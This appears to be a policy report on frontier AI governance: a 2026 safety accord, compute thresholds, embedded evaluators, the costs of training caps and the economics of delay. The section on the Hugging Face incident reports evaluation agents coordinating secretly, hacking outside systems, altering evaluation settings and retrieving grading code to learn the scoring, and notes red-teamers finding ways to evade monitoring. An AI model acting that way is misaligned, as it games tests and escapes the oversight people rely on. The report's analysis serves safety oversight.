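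The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
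2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord sets no FLOP threshold and no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation, though it leaves room for later laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". According to Amodei, the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China.

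Binding federal rules would have to pass Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

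### Is training compute a good sign of danger?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. More computing generally makes a model more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can estimate the amount of computing before training starts, and outsiders can check it more easily than most other facts about a model. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a crude measure, and thought regulators should use tests of the model itself to decide which precautions it needs.

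Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models soon outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much, estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

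The two papers are more compatible than they might seem, since Heim and Koessler never proposed using compute to make the final decision about whether a model is dangerous. In practice, a compute filter needs to miss few dangerous models, and changes in training have made that harder. In 2024, pretraining accounted for almost all of a typical model's training compute. Developers have since gained much more from reinforcement learning and, in some cases, from distillation. Many models also improve when they use more compute on each answer, which adds nothing to training compute.

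Regulators have responded partly by counting more kinds of computing toward their thresholds. SB 53's total includes computing used for reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines include computing used to generate artificial training data. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission can also change the European threshold, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year.

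Newer rules also consider the size of the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that regulators should focus on companies that spend heavily on AI research, since many risks come from how a company behaves rather than from a single model. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial thresholds spare universities and start-ups, but they would also exempt a small company that had distilled a dangerous model, no matter how capable that model was.

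Compute is still a reasonably good way to identify the few companies that officials should watch. It is a poor guide to which of their models are dangerous, and it doesn't show how many copies of a model are running or what they are doing.

### The Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents also ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

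The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe, and worries that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

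Testing before release could not have prevented the attack, which happened during a test, and government approval for commercial release would have come too late. Assessing the risks of running the evaluation, or monitoring the agents better, might have helped. According to a New York Times report that Basu describes, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. SB 53 protects many of the employees who might give such warnings, but managers can still ignore the warnings.

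It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe, so only the fourth could apply here. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. The agents' secret coordination might qualify, since the evaluation was meant to test hacking skills rather than deception. The state keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

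The European law has a similar gap. It generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the July evaluation, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). By then, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations. California sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

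The public learned most of the details from OpenAI's own disclosures and from METR. A second investigation led OpenAI to expand its monitoring of internal agents. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the monitoring system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When the work began, OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs. The company has since said that it monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

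### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Amodei cited the incident in September when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access on September 12.

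Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. The six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some details could help malicious actors and that others, such as how much computing the company uses, are commercially sensitive.

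METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is an example of this in practice. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic made extensive redactions, which it said were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

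The concern is reasonable because publishing methods for accelerating AI research could make the race more dangerous. But redaction means readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR's agreement reduces this problem by letting it disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Regulators could check more if they received the full version. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, but outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of secret data.

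Funding can also compromise an evaluator's independence, because an evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid findings that might lose it the contract. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for its analysis. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm it chose as another evaluator in September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

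OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, each with an agreed subject. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Six people from Apollo have four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

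NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good choices and welcomes the work, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow it. But he points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

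A dispute between Apollo and OpenAI over access became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, if Apollo is right, it may be unable to determine whether the models would act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them if they did.

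Apollo could complain openly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work, but it has no legal right to more access. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, so a regulator or court could settle a dispute over access.

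## Would a strict cap hold back beneficial AI?

Testing and reporting rules cost developers time and money but leave them free to train larger models. A training cap takes that freedom away, and critics say it would also cost the world new medicines, scientific discoveries and safer software. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Important benefits need AI capabilities that do not exist yet.
2. Developers can reach those capabilities only with training runs above the cap.
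3. Existing models cannot supply the benefits instead.
4. Exemptions cannot restore them.

All four have to be true of the same benefit. For example, a cap does not hold back a drug that existing models or a small new model could design. The answer therefore depends on both the benefit and the level of the cap. Whether a loss would be worth accepting depends on the size of the danger.

### Benefits that need new capabilities

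IFP expects more advanced AI to bring faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that models trained on biological data still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations. A model that predicted these effects reliably could help vaccine makers prepare for new variants, though it could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The team behind Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, hopes the model's successors will help simulate whole cells.

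Other benefits depend on more than a better model. In May 2026 Biohub (2026), a nonprofit biomedical research organisation, announced that it had used AI to design proteins that bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, between 36% and 88% of the smallest designs worked, depending on the target. The computer search took days, whereas a single candidate normally takes three or four years to develop. But a promising molecule still has to go through animal studies and clinical trials, which take years however quickly it was found. A more capable model might shorten that stage by predicting which candidates will fail.

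### How much computing specialised models need

Most specialised scientific models take far less computing than a frontier model. The table compares ten of them with four possible caps. "Monitored" means the developer needs approval or some other oversight, as in the MIRI draft between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

| Model and use | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap of 10^22 | Cap of 10^24, monitoring from 10^22 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27, oversight from 10^25 |
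|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M, protein analysis | 1 × 10^21 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| RETFound, disease detection from eye scans | 1 × 10^21 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| AlphaFold 2, protein shapes | 3 × 10^21 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| RFdiffusion3, protein design | 4 × 10^21 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| GraphCast, weather forecasts | 9 × 10^21 | Free, narrowly | Free, narrowly | Free | Free |
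| AlphaFold 3, shapes of molecules bound together | 5 × 10^22 | Banned | Monitored | Free | Free |
| OpenFold3-preview 2, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3 | 1 × 10^23 | Banned | Monitored | Free | Free |
| ESMC 6B, protein analysis and design | 2.4 × 10^23 | Banned | Monitored | Free | Free |
| ESM3, protein design | 1.1 × 10^24 | Banned | Banned | Free | Free |
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters), DNA | 2.3 × 10^24 | Banned | Banned | Free | Free |

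The ESM2 figure comes from *ProtModernBERT* (2026), and the ESMC figure from Biohub's page for its model, *ESMC 6B*. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues give the figures for ESM3 and their own Evo 2 in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The other six are estimates from the number of chips and the length of training, assuming that training used 40% of the chips' 16-bit capacity. For example, *STORM* (2026) reports that OpenFold3-preview 2 trained for 14 days on 256 H100s, and Google DeepMind trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of Google's own AI chips. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, and doubling GraphCast's would put it above 10^22 FLOP.

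Published estimates for AlphaFold 2 differ much more. Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4 implies about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The blogger couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, suggests 50,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The table's figure lies between them and comes from DeepMind's description of the original training, which took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. The highest estimate would bring AlphaFold 2 under monitoring, while the lowest is a fiftieth of the monitoring threshold, so a regulator would need a standard way to count.

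The ten models are among the better known, and most others are smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Their known training compute ranges from 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP, and the largest runs are about a hundredth the size of frontier runs. The report finds that biology models depend more on the amount and quality of data than on computing. The public archive of protein structures used to train every version of AlphaFold has grown from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to 240,000, and many of the additions are near-duplicates, as couteiral notes. But Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind when it built AlphaFold, has said he doesn't think data is the obstacle.

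Better methods also reduce the computing specialised models need. *Emyx* (2026) describes a protein design model that trained in three and a half days on eight chips, a quarter of the chip time RFdiffusion3 took. ProtBERT, an older protein model, took about six times as much computing as ESM2-150M.

Some developers expect larger biology models to be better. Biohub reports in *ESM Cambrian* that its protein models kept improving up to six billion parameters with no sign of diminishing returns. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* says that generalist models trained on varied data are overtaking specialist ones in many fields. But NTI found that purpose-built tools still beat large foundation models at particular tasks in biology.

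Evo 2 illustrates what researchers might lose under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Its developers also trained a version with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens of DNA, which took about 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The treaty would allow that version under supervision but ban the 40-billion-parameter one. The larger model was more sensitive to damage in some small regulatory genes, and its scores correlated more closely with the stability of RNA molecules. These advantages matter to geneticists, but the smaller model can do much of the same work.

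The cap would affect more models over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for the largest specialised protein models has recently grown 2.2-fold a year, with a wide margin of error. If growth continued at that rate from AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, such models would reach 10^24 FLOP around 2028 and 10^25 FLOP around 2031. The computing used for the largest protein language models was growing faster, at 3.7-fold a year, and one of them, ESM3, had passed 10^24 FLOP in 2024.

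The choice of what counts towards the cap could matter as much as the cap's level. SandboxAQ, a company that contributed to OpenFold3, says the project used 5 million GPU-hours beyond training the model, and 40 million synthetic protein structures. Depending on the chips, that is roughly 2 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, many times the estimate for the training run in the table. If this work counted, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would ban OpenFold3. The treaty by Scher and colleagues does not mention data generation in its definition of a training run, but it includes large searches for the best training settings, so a laboratory might have to count its failed trials.

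### Could a capped developer have built the frontier models of 2026?

General-purpose models are a harder case for supporters of a cap. Three results from 2026 give an idea of what is at stake:

- Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.
- OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics.
- In an open-ended AI safety project that IFP describes, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Each side had five to seven days.

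Neither company has published the training compute of the models involved. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26. This suggests that Anthropic's models involved here took perhaps 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's could be similar, but there is less evidence.

The table below also shows how long it would take, as methods improve, for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today to fit under each cap. The shorter time uses IFP's figure of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, and the longer one uses the threefold gain that Scher and colleagues cite.

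| Cap (FLOP) | Could the cap have allowed these models in 2026? | Time until a 10^26 capability fits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | No | 4 to 8 years |
| 10^24 | Almost certainly not | 2 to 4 years |
| 10^25 | Probably not, except perhaps some smaller ones | 1 to 2 years |
| 10^27 | Yes | None |

The times are probably too short, because developers find many improvements through large experiments and increasingly with the help of frontier models. Under the MIRI treaty's research rules, the wait could last as long as the halt. A cap that did not restrict research would sacrifice far fewer benefits but also do less to prevent dangerous models.

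Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a reason to think that developers with little computing will eventually come close to the frontier. They use a formula for how prediction error falls with training compute, C:

Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 in the formula is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. The rest of the loss falls by about 30% with each tenfold increase in computing. Under the formula, increasing computing from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP reduces the loss by 0.21, to 1.90. Another hundredfold increase, to 10^26 FLOP, reduces it by only 0.10, to 1.80.

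In their model, a developer who always spends $1,000 on training falls behind at first, while the leaders increase their spending about 3.6-fold a year. With these numbers, the gap in loss is widest after a little over three years. It then narrows because cheaper chips and better algorithms help both sides, and the leaders gain less from each extra dollar. Under an older formula for how computing affects loss, the gap peaks after about ten years.

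This model supports a cap less than it might seem to. Falling chip prices let someone with $1,000 buy more FLOP every year, but they do not help a developer whose FLOP are capped. Better algorithms help that developer only if research continues. The formula is also limited to how well models imitate a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion holds for reinforcement learning or for training on model-generated data, and developers now rely heavily on both.

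Small differences in error rate can also matter a great deal on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without error 36% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to 12%. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar effect on a standard exam for AI models, where the leading models keep their advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. A cap would therefore do the most to hold back long projects such as scientific research.

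### What existing models can still supply

Supporters of a cap can reply that it limits training but not inference. Under the MIRI treaty, people could keep using Mythos to find vulnerabilities, and software companies already have more of these than they can quickly fix. They could also do more with models that are not yet widely used. Biohub, for example, has made its protein models free to researchers, along with an atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences that covers much biology scientists have never studied.

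People can also adapt existing models to new uses. About one in five of the biology models in Epoch AI's database started from another model, and 58 of them are based on the ESM-2 family. The treaty would let anyone do up to 10^22 FLOP of further training without approval. That is enough to train a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 on about 4 billion more tokens, which could cover a large collection of medical papers. With approval, the limit would be ten times higher.

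A cap could also make more chips available for this work. OpenAI used half of its computing for research and training in 2025, and that half came to roughly 850,000 H100s by the end of the year. A 10^24 FLOP run on that many chips would take about 20 minutes, so nearly all of them would be free for other jobs. Inference often uses chips less efficiently than training, but even at a tenth of the useful rate assumed for training, these chips could run the Llama model to produce about 9 trillion tokens a day, more than half as much text as Meta used to train it. IFP sees great value in spreading existing capabilities more widely.

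Extra inference can partly make up for less training. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to design stretches of DNA that would be open or closed to the cell's machinery in chosen places. At each step, Evo 2 generated many short candidates, and the team used other models to score them and kept the best. The designs improved steadily as the team generated more candidates. A drug company could use the same approach with any model whose outputs it can score.

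This reply depends on whether the cap also limits the use of models. It fails under Miotti's 2023 treaty, which would also have banned the use of larger models. A data centre moratorium, or the limits on chip production that the MIRI treaty allows, would leave fewer chips for inference. Scher and colleagues name inference scaling as a trend that could weaken their agreement, so regulators might eventually restrict inference too.

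Some benefits would still need new models. Extra attempts help most when someone can recognise the right answer, as in a mathematical proof or a software test. They help less when nobody can check the result quickly, as with a prediction of how a drug will affect patients over ten years. They also cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. For example, Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, and found that the model's scores had no relation to how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked.

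### Who would decide that a model is narrow

An exemption for specialised science could restore much of what a 10^24 cap would take away from biology. Officials would need to decide whether a model is narrow, meaning it can do only one kind of task. This is fairly easy for Evo 2, because inspectors could confirm that the training data contain only DNA and that the model cannot write code or plan a project. It would be much harder for a medical assistant that started as a general language model, or a self-driving system that reasons in words. Epoch AI's category of general-purpose biology models includes both Evo 2 and frontier chatbots.

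A narrow model can also be dangerous. The revoked 2023 US order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The threshold for other models was a thousand times higher. Excluding frontier language models, only 1.4% of the biology models in Epoch AI's newer database have any documented safeguards. Brixi and colleagues left viruses out of their model's training data, but warn that further training might undo the effect. An official who granted an exemption because a model could never become superintelligent might overlook that it could help make a pathogen, so each application would need separate reviews for the two risks.

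A university would struggle with the approval process in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues require a country, not the laboratory, to report each run above 10^22 FLOP, so a biologist would have to apply through her government. The draft includes protections for health records in the training data, but a hospital might have no legal right to show its patients' scans to foreign inspectors, and a run can be refused if access is too limited. Even the smallest model in the ESMC family, with 300 million parameters, took 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP to train, enough to need approval.

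The list of approved methods could also restrict specialised science more than the cap does. Evo 2 uses a new architecture that trains up to three times as fast as a standard transformer of the same size on very long sequences. The smaller version is well under the cap, but it could not go ahead until officials had added the architecture to the list. They might hesitate, because a design that makes DNA models faster to train might do the same for language models.

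Hardware rules could affect projects too small to need approval. The treaty limits the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. RFdiffusion3 was trained on 16 H200s, which have more memory than H100s. Together they have about 2,260 gigabytes, above the limit of 1,280, so their owner would have to keep them at a monitored site even though the training run was below 10^22 FLOP. The eight H200s used for *Emyx* would be under the limit.

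No country has run an approval system like this for AI, so the burden on small laboratories is uncertain. The 30-day review in the If Anyone Builds It variant of the treaty gives some idea of the delay. Officials can extend the review any number of times, although a government can appeal. OpenFold3-preview 2 took 14 days to train, so even without an extension, its developers could wait twice as long for permission as for training. Researchers often discover a mistake and start again, but the MIRI draft allows only small changes that officials have approved in advance.

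A large company can hire specialists to apply for approval and work on something else while it waits, but a doctoral student with a three-year grant may choose a smaller project that needs no approval. Nobody would count the research she gave up. Discouraging academic researchers matters because universities produce most published biology models, although companies build more of the best-known ones.

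Better rules could remove much of this burden. Officials could approve whole classes of model in advance, such as those trained only on DNA, proteins or weather records, so that researchers could use them without applying each time. They could also set a firm deadline for their decisions, or offer computing at sites where inspectors already work. But each of these changes would also make cheating easier, because a developer trying to evade the cap would look for the easiest exemption. Officials would have to keep checking that exempt models had not become general-purpose.

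### Safety research needs capable models too

A cap would both help and hinder AI safety research, which is one of the beneficial uses of AI. Researchers would have more time before the next generation of models arrived, and probably more chips. But they could not study or use models more capable than those that already exist.

Much safety work needs only existing models. Researchers can study how a model represents ideas internally, search for ways around its safeguards, or give it further training to see how bad behaviour develops. The treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would allow most of these experiments.

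Other work requires training new models from scratch. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain kind of text in the pretraining data makes models more deceptive. The clearest test is to train two models whose data differ only in whether they include that text. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP for each would let her train models of about 90 billion parameters. Those are large models, but the result might not hold for frontier models trained with a hundred times as much computing. Repeating the experiment at the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model would take 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for each model, which even a 10^25 cap would forbid.

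More capable models might also do safety research themselves, as in the project where Anthropic's models outperformed two people. One experiment with a clear score is weak evidence that AI could solve alignment as a whole, but it suggests that a cap could slow the research meant to make the cap unnecessary.

Scher and colleagues answer that a plan to automate alignment research is an irresponsible gamble. The first systems as capable as people might not solve the hardest problems quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them increases the danger the research is meant to remove. The plan also requires that the AI systems doing the research either share human goals or do useful work under strict control even if they don't, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of either.

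Their argument is stronger against building much more capable models than against using the ones that exist. It also creates a problem for their own treaty, because experts would have to agree that alignment methods would work on superintelligence before the halt could end, but the cap would let researchers test those methods only on much weaker systems. An exemption for safety evaluations, or a shared international project, could perhaps let researchers gather the evidence by training larger models under tight security. It is hard to see how they could gather it otherwise.

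### Findings for each level of cap

A ban above 10^22 FLOP would hold back beneficial AI. It would stop new models like AlphaFold 3 and ESMC, which need far less computing than any frontier model, and might stop some weather models. None of the proposals discussed here would set a ban that low. Requiring approval above 10^22 FLOP could work if decisions were quick and officials approved ordinary scientific methods in advance.

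A cap of 10^24 FLOP would hold back beneficial general-purpose AI, but not most of today's specialised scientific work. Developers could keep making most biology, weather and medical imaging models, and exemptions could cover the few that are too large. They could not train new models like those behind the most impressive results of 2026. Wider use of existing models would provide some of the lost benefits, probably for years, but not those that need better judgement or new knowledge. The loss would be much larger if the cap came with the research restrictions in the MIRI treaty.

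A cap of 10^25 would allow every specialised model in the table, since it is more than four times the computing Evo 2 needed. It would still block most new frontier models at first. If research into better methods continued, models with today's frontier capabilities could be trained under the cap within a few years, so most benefits would be delayed rather than lost. The same improvements would also allow models with dangerous capabilities to be trained under the cap.

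A cap of 10^27 would have blocked no known model so far. It could start blocking models within a year or two if frontier training runs grew fivefold a year again. Until it does, any loss of benefits would come from the licences and other restrictions that accompany the cap in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan. There is no good evidence yet about which benefits would need runs above the cap.

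## What a delay costs and what it buys

Postponing a benefit does harm, because some people die or stay ill while they wait. A delay can still be worthwhile if it makes a catastrophe less likely, so the choice depends on how much each year of waiting reduces that risk.

### A simple model

Suppose a delay of d years forgoes benefits worth b a year and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from p0 to p1. If the catastrophe would destroy value V, the delay pays when:

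(p0 − p1) × V > d × b

The left side is the expected loss that the delay prevents, and the right side is what people give up by waiting.

For example, about 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so b is 30 million lives, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. A five-year delay then costs 150 million lives. Whether it pays depends on the safety work done in those five years:

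- If the chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 5%, the delay saves 400 million lives on average, so it pays.
- If the chance falls only from 10% to 9%, the delay saves 80 million lives on average, so it does not.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how far the risk falls, and the delay breaks even at a fall of about 0.4 percentage points a year. The starting risk matters less, because a fall from 50% to 49% saves as many lives as a fall from 10% to 9%, though a high starting risk leaves more room for improvement.

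The model leaves out other disasters. Safe superintelligence might prevent engineered pandemics or nuclear war, so a delay would leave people exposed to them for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks. If other disasters have a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, and safe AI would prevent them, each year of delay adds 8 million deaths on average. The break-even point then rises to almost 0.5 percentage points a year.

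### Bostrom's case for short delays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, now argues that long delays are usually a mistake for people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

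That result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

Governments can also wait while the technology gets safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, t, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), m1 is the yearly death rate afterwards (about 0.07%), and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. Under this formula, a negative result means it is best not to delay. The table shows the results for several cases.

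| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough if safety work goes very fast, but if it goes very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, unless the risk is extremely high.

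The best delay also depends heavily on the assumed death rate. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that 2.5% a year is too high, because 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people is 0.75%. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, using the lower rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. The right rate is probably between the two, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

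In a more detailed model, Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once human-level AI exists, because researchers could then test the real system. He would therefore move quickly to that point and pause for some months or a few years before wide use. On this view, a strict training cap today would come too early, and people who saw no benefit from it might refuse a more useful pause later. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

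The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the case for moving fast "abhorrent" (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally prefer faster development, though he accepts that they may also care about their grandchildren or judge the risk differently.

### Jones on growth and risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. His answer depends on γ (gamma), a number that represents how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches an upper limit as income grows.

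| Value of γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite income would justify an extinction risk of only about 7%. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk, because extinction and ordinary deaths both take away years of life. Lost income is therefore a fairly weak argument against a delay that makes AI safer, and lost cures are a stronger one.

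The table compares using AI with never using it, but Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk has fallen. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to Jones's model. After Houlden corrected a coding error in 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that in most of the cases it examines, it is worth spending at least 1% of national output every year to reduce the risk from AI, even with no weight on future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person. A delay is one way to spend on safety, but it is a good one only if it reduces risk more cheaply than alternatives such as funding more safety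 research.

### The weight of future people

Human extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom sets their interests aside in this paper. Carlsmith calls this "a morally glaring omission" when the choice affects humanity's whole future.

If V includes future generations, it becomes so large that the benefits lost during a few years' delay hardly matter. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that some other disaster ends civilisation first. Carlsmith puts that chance at roughly 0.1% a year, so a delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. If only people alive today count, the cut would need to be up to about one point a year. Carlsmith thinks either is quite achievable for at least a few years, if the risk starts moderately high. The delay in the second example above cut the risk by 0.2 points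 a year, which is enough for someone who cares mainly about future generations but not for someone who counts only people alive today.

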